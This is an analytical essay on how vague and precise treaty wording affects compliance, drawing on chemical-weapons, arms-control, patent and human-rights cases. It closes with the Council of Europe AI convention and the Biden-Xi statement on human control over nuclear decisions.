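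The evidence about general words is much better than the evidence about vague ones. In the imprecise text, Canfil made two of the four varied clauses general and two vague. He mixed them on purpose, reasoning that if lawyers still agreed despite the vague clauses, the general ones must have outweighed them. But nobody read a text that was only vague, so the experiment can't show that vague words divide readers. It also can't show how strong the effect of the general clauses would have been alone.

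An average score can also hide disagreement. A group averages +1 if everyone answers +1, but also if two-thirds answer +3 and one-third answer −3. The second group would have a serious dispute about compliance. Canfil's main results describe which way lawyers leaned on average, but a treaty negotiator would also want to know how much they disagreed.

The finding about precise text depends partly on which precise text Canfil chose. He designed the novel satellite to fall outside a definition based on planetary orbits. A definition based on weight would have been just as precise and would have covered XNS however it moved. The experiment is therefore good evidence against defining a technology by a feature that engineers can easily change, but weaker evidence against precision in general.

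The sample also limits the conclusions. A third of the participants were not American, and Canfil found no differences by legal tradition or type of government. But only about one in ten, roughly 45 people, came from an autocratic country. That left fewer than six for each combination, so the study could have detected only a very large difference. All the participants also had ties to American law schools, where they learned similar ways of reading a text. A legal adviser who had trained and worked only in Moscow or Beijing might read the same text differently.

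The result about the client is the most doubtful. Canfil argues that the prizes gave contestants a reason to write what the client wanted to hear. But the contest scored entries on clarity, logic and persuasiveness, and one judge was a senior law professor, so contestants had at least as much reason to write something a professor would respect. They also had no job or country at risk, and so were under much less pressure than Lord Goldsmith was when he advised on the invasion of Iraq. Canfil accepts that governments use their lawyers differently, and that some want only the best justification for a decision they have already made.

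Even for the contest, a non-significant result does not rule out a small effect. Assuming scores typically varied by two points around the average, the client's influence would plausibly be between about −0.6 and +0.1. That is small compared with the effect of the wording, but it might change the advice in a close case.

### Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil adds two historical cases. The first is meant to show a precise treaty failing. Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of dangerous chemicals, called schedules, which did not include novichoks. In March 2018 somebody used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain, in Salisbury, England. According to Canfil, the convention bans chemicals by listing their exact structures, so other members could not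 accuse Russia of a violation and had to amend the lists.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the convention allows, such as medicine. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that the treaty therefore prohibited the use of novichoks as weapons even before they were listed. Costanzi (2023) adds in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* that the same article covers weapons unknown to the negotiators. Western governments accused Russia of using a novichok, and on 15 March 2018 the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States declared that such use by a member state clearly violated the convention.

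The dispute was mainly about facts. Canfil writes that everyone agreed Russia was behind the attack, but Costanzi and Koblentz report that Russia has consistently denied this and denied ever researching novichoks. A clearer list would not have changed those denials.

Canfil also gets the casualties wrong. He writes that Skripal, his daughter and four other people died. The Skripals survived, and the article he cites, by Costanzi and Koblentz, reports one death, months later. In late June Dawn Sturgess, who lived in nearby Amesbury, sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and died nine days later. The mistake doesn't affect the legal argument, but it is a reason to check the other details of the case.

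The schedules do have the weakness that Canfil describes. They determine which chemicals states must declare and which facilities inspectors visit, so an unlisted agent largely escapes routine checks. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two large families of novichoks in October 2018. Russia objected and made its own proposal, and the members did not agree on a combined list until November 2019. One of the new entries covered a single compound instead of its whole family. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that states could exploit this gap by developing close relatives of the listed compound. Four months later somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a novichok that, as Canfil notes, was still not on any schedule.

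The convention thus contains both a general ban and precise lists. The ban determines whether an attack was unlawful, while the lists specify what governments must declare and what inspectors look for. Canfil suggests that a general ban on "all weaponizable nerve agents" would have prevented Russia from claiming to comply, but the existing ban was already wider than that. The novichok case still supports his theory that general words cope well with new technology, but it does so because the convention had a general ban, not because it lacked one.

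The war in Syria shows that a general ban can't by itself stop a state from obtaining and using a weapon. Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because waterworks and factories need it. Using it as a weapon is plainly illegal under Article II, but Syria could still obtain it after joining the convention in 2013, and most of the later attacks used it. Costanzi cites figures from a Berlin research institute showing that 38 chemical attacks killed 1,444 people before Syria joined and 311 attacks killed 517 people afterwards. He attributes the lower death toll to the destruction, under inspection, of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Syria had declared.

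The comparison is weaker than it looks because a single attack with the nerve agent sarin, on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, caused at least 1,200 of the earlier deaths. The other early attacks killed at most about seven people each on average, and the later ones fewer than two. But if the inspections prevented a second attack on the scale of Ghouta, they saved more lives than the averages show.

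### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

Canfil's second case is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The text is fewer than 350 words long and does not mention tear gas. In March 1965 the press reported that American and South Vietnamese forces were using strong new tear gases in combat. The United States had helped write the protocol but had never ratified it.

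American officials first treated the criticism as a joke. But in 1969 the Nixon administration wanted to join the protocol to gain influence over new talks on chemical weapons, so it reviewed whether it could join and still use tear gas. The review concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" favoured the reading that banned tear gas. Australia and Portugal were the only allies that would openly support the American reading, and officials worried that insisting on it would make the United States look like a lawbreaker. Canfil takes this account from documents in American archives, and the documents are good evidence that a general phrase can restrain a powerful government even when nobody can take that government to court.

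He overstates how the case ended, though. He writes that President Ford gave up tear gas in war by signing Executive Order 11850 in 1975. The order renounced only the *first* use of riot control agents in war, and it made an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives". It gave four examples:

- controlling rioting prisoners of war
- reducing civilian casualties when an enemy hides behind civilians
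- rescuing downed aircrews and escaping prisoners in remote areas
- protecting convoys behind the front from rioters, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

The president had to approve any such use in advance. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it forbade the president to alter or eliminate the order.

Ford also presented the order as "national policy", not as something the protocol required. Fred Iklé, the political scientist who had written about Yalta and who by then headed the American arms control agency, told the Senate in December 1974 that the administration still held to its own understanding of what the protocol covered. The general wording had led the United States to give up most battlefield uses of tear gas, as other governments could see, but there was no agreed reading, and Washington could maintain that it had conceded no legal point.

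Other governments were also divided, so Canfil's statement that governments "always" interpreted the protocol expansively is too strong. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed the broad reading by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained. Two months later Britain announced that CS, the main modern tear gas, lay outside the protocol. Costanzi also notes that most countries treated the protocol as a ban on first use only and kept the option of retaliating with gas.

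It is also hard to tell how much of the restraint came from the wording. The English text has "or other gases", but the equally authentic French text has *ou similaires*, "or similar", which is narrower and leaves open how similar a gas must be. Britain pointed out the difference in 1930, and France and several other governments replied that the ban included tear gas. By 1969, supporters of the broad reading could cite almost forty years of official statements as well as the general wording. Canfil does not separate the effect of the statements from that of the wording.

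### Firm and flexible wording in human rights standards

Both of Canfil's cases concern how governments interpret a rule once a dispute has begun. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, ask the earlier question of whether governments do less when a provision is worded more loosely.

The effect of vague wording on compliance is difficult to measure because negotiators tend to use it for controversial duties. If states then neglect those duties, either the wording or the controversy could be the reason. Linos and Pegram therefore looked for a text whose wording had little to do with how hard each provision was to carry out. They chose the Paris Principles, a set of standards for national human rights institutions, which are public agencies that investigate abuses and advise on laws.

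Fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days in 1991, and few of them represented governments. Four members of a small working group, from Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately drafted a set of principles, which the full meeting adopted on the last day without debate. Two years later the UN General Assembly endorsed the text unchanged and without a vote. Some observers suspect that many delegations did not know what they were approving.

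Linos and Pegram coded 22 safeguards in the founding rules of national human rights institutions in 107 countries. The Paris Principles recommend eight of these firmly, usually with "shall". They recommend nine flexibly, in wording that is vague, optional or conditional and usually includes "may". They omit the other five. For example, the principles firmly recommend that an institution be able to start its own investigations, but recommend the power to compel witnesses only flexibly. They do not mention protecting an institution's leaders from arbitrary dismissal, although experts rated this among the most important safeguards.

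Countries that set up an institution after the Paris meeting adopted a safeguard with a probability of 0.55 if the principles omitted it and 0.74 if they firmly recommended it. A flexible recommendation had no measurable effect compared with an omission. The difference between omission and firm recommendation was greater in authoritarian states (0.42 to 0.81) than in democracies (0.60 to 0.73).

Linos and Pegram also compared these institutions with older ones:

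| Countries | Wording in the principles | Chance of having the safeguard, institutions set up before Paris | After Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Firm | 65% | 78% |
| All | Flexible | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | Firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies | Flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 65% | 81% |
| Authoritarian states | Flexible | 64% | 44% |

They suggest that authoritarian governments concentrated on the firm recommendations, which outsiders could easily check, and put less effort into the rest. A government could point to a new institution that met the clear standards but had no power to make an official testify. On this account, soft wording can do harm by letting a state earn credit for the firm parts of a text while doing less elsewhere.

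The evidence that flexible wording did no better than omitting a safeguard is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Omitted safeguards also became rarer in authoritarian states, and flexibly worded ones did not decline significantly more. The before-and-after comparison also covers different countries, and the version that controls for wealth, region and other characteristics includes only 30 authoritarian states.

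A more basic problem is that the data cover only 22 safeguards. The main comparison includes 71 countries, which gives more than 1,500 observations, but the wording varies only across the 22 safeguards, so a few unusual ones could influence the result. Linos and Pegram tested for this by leaving some safeguards out. They also found that firm and flexible safeguards had been equally common before 1991 and were about equally hard to implement, which makes it less likely that the drafters had simply used firm wording for the easy ones.

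The study reveals little about vagueness itself, since its flexible group combines vague words with options and conditions. Its findings apply most closely to the soft verbs in Security Council texts, such as "called upon" in the 2015 resolution on Iran. The principles it examined were not binding and concerned how governments set up agencies at home. Linos and Pegram have since applied their findings to climate agreements, warning that states may concentrate on firm duties to cut emissions and neglect looser ones on adaptation. This is plausible, but their data do not test it. In arms control, a rival's army has a much stronger reason to watch how a state handles loosely worded duties.

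### Ambiguity in franchise contracts

Research on private contracts is more favourable to open wording. *Effect of Contract Ambiguity in Interorganizational Governance* (Zheng, Griffith and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies of franchising, in which a company lets local owners run businesses under its brand. When contracts were more ambiguous about what the company owed the owners, owners filed fewer lawsuits and there were more attempts to solve problems by discussing each side's interests instead of its rights.

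Owners may have sued less because unclear contracts gave them little chance of winning, rather than because they were satisfied. Zheng and colleagues found that the reduction in lawsuits was larger where the company offered more training, which suggests that some owners valued the relationship. The reduction was smaller where owners had their own association. One explanation is that organised owners could share the cost of a case, so ambiguity reduced lawsuits partly by discouraging weaker parties from suing. The result is therefore better evidence about a large company and its dependants than about two rival states.

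### Measurements that are still missing

The simplest missing experiment would separate the general and vague clauses that Canfil combined. Researchers could write one precise treaty, one with only general terms, one with only vague terms and one with both, and give each to lawyers who advise opposing governments. They could then count how often opposing lawyers classify the same device differently. If 70 percent of one side's lawyers call it restricted and 30 percent of the other's do, a random pair with one lawyer from each side will disagree 58 percent of the time. That figure would help a negotiator more than an average score because it approximates the chance of a dispute once the device appears.

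It also seems that nobody has measured how often deliberately open clauses in arms treaties lead to compliance disputes. Historians write about the SS-19 missile and the ABM Treaty because governments argued over them, and have written much less about clauses that caused no trouble, such as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's allowance for slight breaches. A fair count would have to include those clauses too, and would require archival research to establish which ones the negotiators left open on purpose.

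Even a complete count could mislead, because negotiators use vague words for the subjects they disagree about most. Suppose half of all treaty clauses deal with contentious subjects and half with easy ones, and disputes arise over 40 percent of the contentious clauses and 10 percent of the easy ones, regardless of wording. If negotiators write 80 percent of the contentious clauses and 20 percent of the easy ones vaguely, disputes will arise over 34 percent of vague clauses and 16 percent of precise ones. Vague clauses would appear about twice as likely to lead to disputes, even though their wording caused none.

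## How unsettled terms are closed after signature

A term that was vague at signature may have a fairly exact meaning ten years later, so any count of disputes over open clauses also has to allow for time. The parties can define the term through a joint commission, a vote of the treaty's members or their own national laws. They can also amend the treaty, but this is slow and usually easy to block.

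### The commission that defined "tested in an ABM mode"

In December 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where they later argued about the SS-19 missile. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing, describes how it worked. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no judge and no outside members, so it could make decisions only when both governments agreed. Its rules kept the proceedings private unless both commissioners consented to publication.

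One term it worked on came from the ABM Treaty, which barred each side from testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. Without the ban, a country could have built a nationwide missile defence from weapons it said were for shooting down aircraft. In April 1972 the United States stated on its own that it would consider a radar to have been tested in an ABM mode if, for example, the radar measured a target missile as it re-entered the atmosphere.

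In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system, had tracked long-range missiles during tests. The Soviet Union might have been adapting the SA-5 for missile defence, or only using its radar as a measuring instrument. When the United States raised the matter in early 1975, Moscow denied any missile-defence testing and said the ABM Treaty did not limit radars used as instruments. The activity stopped soon afterwards.

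In 1978 the two governments then agreed on how to interpret "tested in an ABM mode", in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*. A radar meets the description if, for example, it has tracked a strategic missile and guided an ABM interceptor towards it, even if the interceptor missed. A radar does not count merely because a missile crossed its field of view during normal operation. Early-warning radars and radars that track objects in space are exempt.

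This definition is narrower than the American one of 1972, because measuring a missile is no longer enough to meet it. But in a separate clause, both sides promised not to use air-defence radars at test ranges to measure strategic missiles. The United States gave up part of its definition but got a ban on the conduct that had worried it. Moscow could not have repeated its 1975 explanation under the new text.

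The statement left some cases open, and for these the two governments agreed only to keep talking. If either side built interceptors that needed no radar guidance, the commission would have to discuss them again. The commission would also consider doubts about particular radars and resolve them "on a mutually acceptable basis". *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* and the matching *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, by the American and Soviet commissioners, add that these doubts included whether a radar was an ABM radar. That could matter a great deal, since an interceptor's status may depend on whether an ABM radar guided it.

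Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the senators that general language like this often made it easier to challenge suspicious activity, whereas exact numerical limits on ABM testing might have invited the Soviet Union to design equipment just outside them. He made the same case for the loose wording on concealing missile-test data, but the argument worked less well there, as the later dispute over encryption showed.

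Graybeal also thought that privacy helped, because the two sides could discuss an ambiguous activity before outsiders called it a violation. But privacy meant that the public had to take the results on trust. When Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, wrote that Moscow had flagrantly violated its treaties, Graybeal replied in a closed hearing that Laird had stretched the facts considerably. Senator Charles Percy complained that senators had to convince voters without being able to show them the evidence.

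Treaty commissions have a fairly good record. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, calls them generally effective and notes that the START commission issued more than 100 agreements and joint statements. Podvig and Woolf add that they work best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute. But the Standing Consultative Commission could not settle the argument over the SS-19 missile, which passed to the SALT II negotiators. The United States also raised the issue of the Krasnoyarsk radar in that commission in 1983, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989.

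The commission also depended on domestic politics. In 1997 it completed texts to distinguish defences against shorter-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from defences against strategic missiles. The delegations were to refer the texts to their governments for approval, according to an announcement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The governments signed them that September, but President Clinton never sent them to the Senate and they never took effect. The commission's 1974 procedures for dismantling old launchers had taken effect without a Senate vote, because American officials said the procedures added no new limits.

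### Chemicals for "law enforcement"

When a treaty has nearly 200 members, private talks between two governments can rarely settle an unclear term. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but does not define law enforcement. It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The word "including" suggests that the police may use other chemicals too. Some governments thought only riot control agents were lawful against crowds or hostage-takers. Others thought the police could use stronger substances if the types and quantities suited a police operation.

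In October 2002, about 40 armed Chechens took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. On the third night, Russian forces pumped an aerosol through the ventilation system, waited for it to knock people out and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the chemical's effects. Russia's health minister said it was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Ten years later, British government chemists reported traces of two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

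Tear gas irritates the eyes and makes people leave. An opioid acts on the central nervous system, so people lose consciousness, stay where they are and keep inhaling it as their breathing slows. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient, but nobody can do that in a theatre, where a child beside a vent may inhale far more than a man at the back. Russia's defenders replied that the hostage-takers had explosives and might have killed everyone. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, but that the rescue was badly planned.

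No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention brought a formal case against Russia. Switzerland and later Australia pressed the members to discuss such chemicals, and by 2021 they and the United States had enough support to propose a decision. The convention's Executive Council recommended it in March, and the members' annual conference adopted it on 1 December by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The conference must try to reach consensus on matters of substance, but if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Abstentions don't count as votes, so the proposal needed 64 of the 95 votes cast.

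The decision states that the aerosol use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It does not affect tear gas or hospital anaesthetics.

Russia, China and Iran were among those who voted against the decision. They objected mainly that it changed the convention without following the amendment procedure, that nobody had agreed on a definition of the chemicals, and that such a question required consensus. The objection about definitions has some force, since caffeine also acts on the central nervous system. But the words "aerosolised use" exclude most harmless cases, and a government that sprayed an opioid into a building could hardly claim to be unsure whether the decision applied.

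The objection about amendment is stronger, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the convention, so Russia could have blocked one. The supporters answered that they were only clarifying what "law enforcement" already meant, and the convention does allow the conference to decide any question within its scope.

This leaves the decision with an intermediate legal status. Ifft notes that decisions by arms control organisations, unlike those of the Security Council, do not bind their member states. Nor is the decision a subsequent agreement under the Vienna Convention, because ten parties voted against it. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat International Whaling Commission resolutions that Japan and others had not supported as subsequent agreements. Russia can therefore maintain its own reading, but it can no longer argue that other governments have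 accepted that reading through silence. The 85 states that supported the decision would also find it hard to use such a weapon themselves.

### How Brazil and Argentina defined patent "abuse"

A government that can't get others to agree on what a treaty term means may write its own definition into national law. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) took effect in 1995 and required many developing countries to protect drug patents for the first time. It also accepted that governments might need "appropriate measures" to prevent the "abuse" of patents, but defined neither term. One such measure is a compulsory licence, which lets someone make or import a patented product without the patent owner's permission, usually for a fee.

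In 1996 Argentina and Brazil each set out in law when they could issue these licences. Argentina treated anti-competitive practices by a patent owner as abuse of a dominant position. Brazil also listed failure to exploit a patent as a ground, which could include importing a drug instead of making it in Brazil. Brazil was expanding its free HIV treatment programme, and the threat of a licence strengthened its position in price negotiations with foreign companies.

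The United States started WTO disputes against Brazil and Argentina in mid-2000. It argued that TRIPS barred discrimination between imported and locally made products, so a company that imported its drug had not abused its patent. Brazil could point to an older patent treaty, partly incorporated into TRIPS, that gives "failure to work" a patent as an example of abuse. In June 2001 the United States dropped its case against Brazil. Brazil kept its law but promised to talk to Washington before using the disputed provision against an American patent. Argentina settled in 2002.

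Neither case produced a ruling on what "abuse" meant. A ruling would have guided later disputes involving any WTO member, so a loss would have harmed either side well beyond the one case. The settlements let Brazil apply its own definition while the United States continued to reject it.

In November 2001, all the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health, which recognised that each member has "the freedom to determine the grounds" for compulsory licences. Each could also decide what counted as a national emergency, in which it need not first negotiate with the patent owner. The declaration named HIV, tuberculosis and malaria as possible examples. A few weeks earlier, during the anthrax attacks, American officials had threatened to override a German company's patent on an antibiotic, which made it awkward for Washington to oppose the principle.

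The declaration clarified who decides what counts as "abuse" or "emergency" but did not define either term. It has more legal weight than the 2021 decision on chemicals because the members adopted it by consensus. In 2018 a WTO panel considered that the relevant paragraph could count as a subsequent agreement on how to read TRIPS. Brazil issued its first compulsory licence for an HIV drug, efavirenz, in 2007, on grounds of public interest rather than under the disputed clause about local manufacture.

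The declaration could not remove an obstacle that was clear in the text. TRIPS required producers under a compulsory licence to supply mainly their home market, so a country without drug factories had trouble finding a supplier. Members agreed on a temporary waiver in 2003 and an amendment in 2005, but the amendment took effect only in 2017.

### Votes, vetoes and delays

| Route and example | What it requires | Time taken | Who can block it |
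|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commission: "tested in an ABM mode" | Agreement between two governments | Over three years after the United States raised the SA-5 | Either government |
| Conference vote: "law enforcement" | Two-thirds of those voting for or against, if consensus fails | 19 years after the siege, but nine months after the Council's recommendation | More than a third of those voting |
| National law: patent "abuse" | One country's legislative procedure | About a year after TRIPS took effect | No other state, though WTO members can challenge it |
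| Joint declaration: Doha | Consensus | About five months after the first special WTO meeting on the subject | Any member |
| Amendment: exports of licensed drugs | Acceptance by two-thirds of WTO members | 11 years after adoption | More than a third, by not accepting it |

Brazil could define "abuse" without any other government's permission, so its definition did not bind the United States. The commission and the Doha meeting needed the agreement of the states most likely to object, which made their texts harder to dispute afterwards. Russia could not veto the conference vote, so the result could not commit Russia.

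Politics caused the delays at least as much as the voting rules did. For most of the 19 years after the Moscow siege, there was no proposal to vote on. WTO members moved faster because people were dying of AIDS while governments argued about patents, and because several developing countries had already adopted laws that they wanted other members to accept.

### Unclear rules or broken promises?

Governments have more reason to invest in these procedures if unclear rules cause much of the apparent cheating. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states seldom break treaties because they have calculated that doing so serves their interests. More often, the treaty's language is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time. The paper treats ambiguity as a defence to a charge of breach, since there is strictly no violation if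 the other parties accept in good faith that the rule allowed the conduct.

They say that nearly all the violations the United States alleged against the Soviet Union were open to real argument. The exception was the Krasnoyarsk radar. More precise drafting would help only up to a point, because a long list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing from it is allowed. They would therefore rely more on consultation and persuasion than on punishment.

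Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure how often states comply in general. Their working assumption is that states tend to comply, and they argue that this directs attention to useful ways of improving compliance. They also concede that states sometimes exploit unclear terms on purpose. The Soviet Union stretched the ABM Treaty's rule on where early-warning radars could be located by building some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States did not react, and some observers thought that this encouraged Moscow to build the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

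Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may show only that states sign easy treaties. They imagine a school board member checking whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has harmed the orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds as few as in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a state may comply with a treaty without any threat of punishment because the treaty requires little beyond what the state would have done anyway.

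They call the size of the required change the "depth" of cooperation, and illustrate it with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. In their model, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to uphold a 5 percent tariff cut. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer punishments. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't uphold a cut of more than about 37 percent.

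In the model, settling an open term can make a treaty harder to enforce. Suppose the treaty required a "significant" cut and both countries treated 5 percent as enough. If a commission later ruled that "significant" meant 30 percent, the ruling would remove the ambiguity but make cheating more tempting. The countries would then need a stronger threat to deter cheating than they did before the ruling.

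The SA-5 case fits both theories. Moscow stopped after a private complaint, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but it may have given up little by stopping. Podvig and Woolf note that the early arms treaties often confirmed choices about forces that the two governments would probably have made anyway, which gives Downs and colleagues some support. For example, the American Senate had nearly ended funding for missile defences years before the ABM Treaty.

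Chayes and Chayes are probably right that many accusations begin with a real disagreement about the rule. But this doesn't show that ambiguity matters more than bad faith, because a government planning to evade a duty also has good reason to prefer unclear wording. Procedures for clarifying terms can settle honest disagreements, but a state that has decided to evade a burdensome duty can use them to gain time.

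### "Disciplined ambiguity" after New START

Some analysts now propose managing uncertainty about nuclear forces without a binding treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, lapsed on 5 February 2026, as CISAC's *What comes after New START?* records. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that a similar treaty with equal ceilings would not work for the United States, Russia and China, because Washington would not let the other two each match its forces and they would not accept a combined total below the American one.

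It proposes "disciplined ambiguity" instead. Governments would exchange data, declare how they plan to develop their forces and endorse overall benchmarks that discourage "major expansions". Monitors would check whether each country's forces are consistent with its declared plans, without trying to verify exact numbers. The aim is to disclose enough to prevent worst-case fears while keeping operational details secret.

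The proposal uses "ambiguity" mainly for doubt about facts, such as how many missiles a country has or intends to build, whereas constructive ambiguity concerns what a text means. But the proposal would also leave some wording open. According to the American figures it cites, China has about 600 warheads and could have 1,000 by 2030. The proposal does not specify whether an increase of two-thirds would be "major". If China declared in advance that it planned to have 1,000, it could reach that number without departing from its plan.

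Each government would therefore set much of its own standard, as Brazil did for patents, but others would have no tribunal in which to challenge it. The arrangement might still be useful, because rivals could compare a published plan with satellite pictures, and a country that exceeded its own figure would struggle to blame the wording. It would also be easier to start than a treaty, because governments could begin with parallel declarations that their legislatures would not need to ratify. Ifft warns, however, that the public and the media often miss the difference between political and legal commitments. If China or Russia changed its plan, American politicians might accuse it of breaking a promise, even though it had not made one.

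## Ambiguous wording in AI agreements already made

Governments have made legal and political commitments about AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI will bind its parties once enough of them ratify it. The United States and China have only published accounts of what their presidents agreed.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* reports that the EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, also took part in the talks.

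One of the main disagreements was over private companies. According to press reports from the talks, the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public authorities, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. The December 2023 draft on Digital Policy Alert's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still had rival wordings in square brackets, even in the preamble. One option mentioned data protection only as a right "for Parties to" a 1981 European treaty, which would have suited governments that had never joined it.

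The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) gives parties a softer duty regarding companies, rather than simply covering companies or leaving them out. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the convention's main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration later.

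Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. The Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

By late October 2026, three of the 21 signatories had made declarations about companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* contains the texts of these declarations.

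| Party | Promise about private companies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | To apply the main chapters to them | How the chapters' own general principles apply to a given case |
| European Union | To apply the main chapters by implementing its AI Act | Whether the act covers everything in those chapters |
| Ukraine | To take "other appropriate measures" | Which measures, and whether they are enough |

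Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and unfairly rejects members of a minority. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles on equality and its rules on remedies to such a company. A government that made Ukraine's declaration might pass a law, or it might publish a voluntary code and call that appropriate. A critic could object that the convention is meant to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights, so a code that companies can ignore isn't enough. The government could reply that Ukraine's option would be pointless if it required the same as Norway's.

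The duty to make a declaration improves on ordinary constructive ambiguity because each government has to tell the others, before a dispute begins, which option it has chosen. But a government can meet this duty with an almost empty declaration. Ukraine's declaration largely repeats the words of Article 3 and names no measures.

The exclusion for national security is looser. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", although these must still comply with international law. National defence is entirely outside the convention's scope, but the convention does not define national security interests or specify who decides whether an activity is related to them. A police force might buy a face-recognition program to find terrorism suspects and later use it on a crowd of protesters. The government could say the protest threatened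 national security, while its critics call this ordinary policing. Both sides could cite the Council of Europe's explanatory report, which keeps ordinary law enforcement within the convention's scope, but only where national security interests are not at stake.

The open wording helped to win signatures from the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan, but none of them has ratified the convention or made a declaration about companies. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and was still the only party to have done so by late October. The convention takes effect about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three.

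No compliance dispute has arisen, because nobody has to comply with the convention yet. If one does, it will probably go to negotiation or a conference of the parties, since the convention does not provide for taking disputes to court.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and discussed who should decide to use nuclear weapons. They signed no joint text, and each government published its own account. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints these two accounts together. China's foreign ministry published a second account the next day, with more about AI.

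| Subject | The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) | First Chinese account | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to use nuclear weapons | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over it | The presidents "stressed the need to maintain human control" over it | The presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over it |
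| Military AI | Both should consider the risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned | Almost the same as the American account |
| Risks of AI in general | Both should address them and improve safety | Not mentioned | Almost the same as the American account |

The English versions of the nuclear promise match almost word for word. The Chinese ministry left the passages on risk and military AI out of its first account but restored them in its second within a day, so the omission is weak evidence of a disagreement.

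The nuclear sentence comes in a passage about AI, so readers naturally take it as a promise not to let a machine launch a nuclear weapon, though the sentence itself doesn't mention AI. It also doesn't specify where "the decision" begins.

Suppose satellites detect a flash of heat, and a program identifies it as twelve missiles that will land in 30 minutes. Officers spend ten minutes on checks, and any order to retaliate must go out at least ten minutes before impact, which leaves the president ten minutes to decide. A second program recommends a response and a list of targets, and the president approves it.

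On a narrow reading, a human controlled the decision because the president could have refused. On a wider reading, human control also requires that people can test the warning and the advice, which the president could hardly do in ten minutes. The soldiers who fired a Patriot missile at a British jet in 2003 faced a similar problem. Targeting meets either standard more easily when officers have months to review an AI's proposals for a war plan than when they receive a new list of targets during an attack.

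The narrow reading has better support. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Those words would cover early warning and advice, but neither government used them in Lima. A few weeks before the meeting, General Anthony Cotton, the commander of American nuclear forces, said his command was developing AI tools to support leaders' decisions. Biden probably did not mean to give up those tools. The separate sentence on military AI also suggests that the two governments put such tools under the much weaker promise to be prudent.

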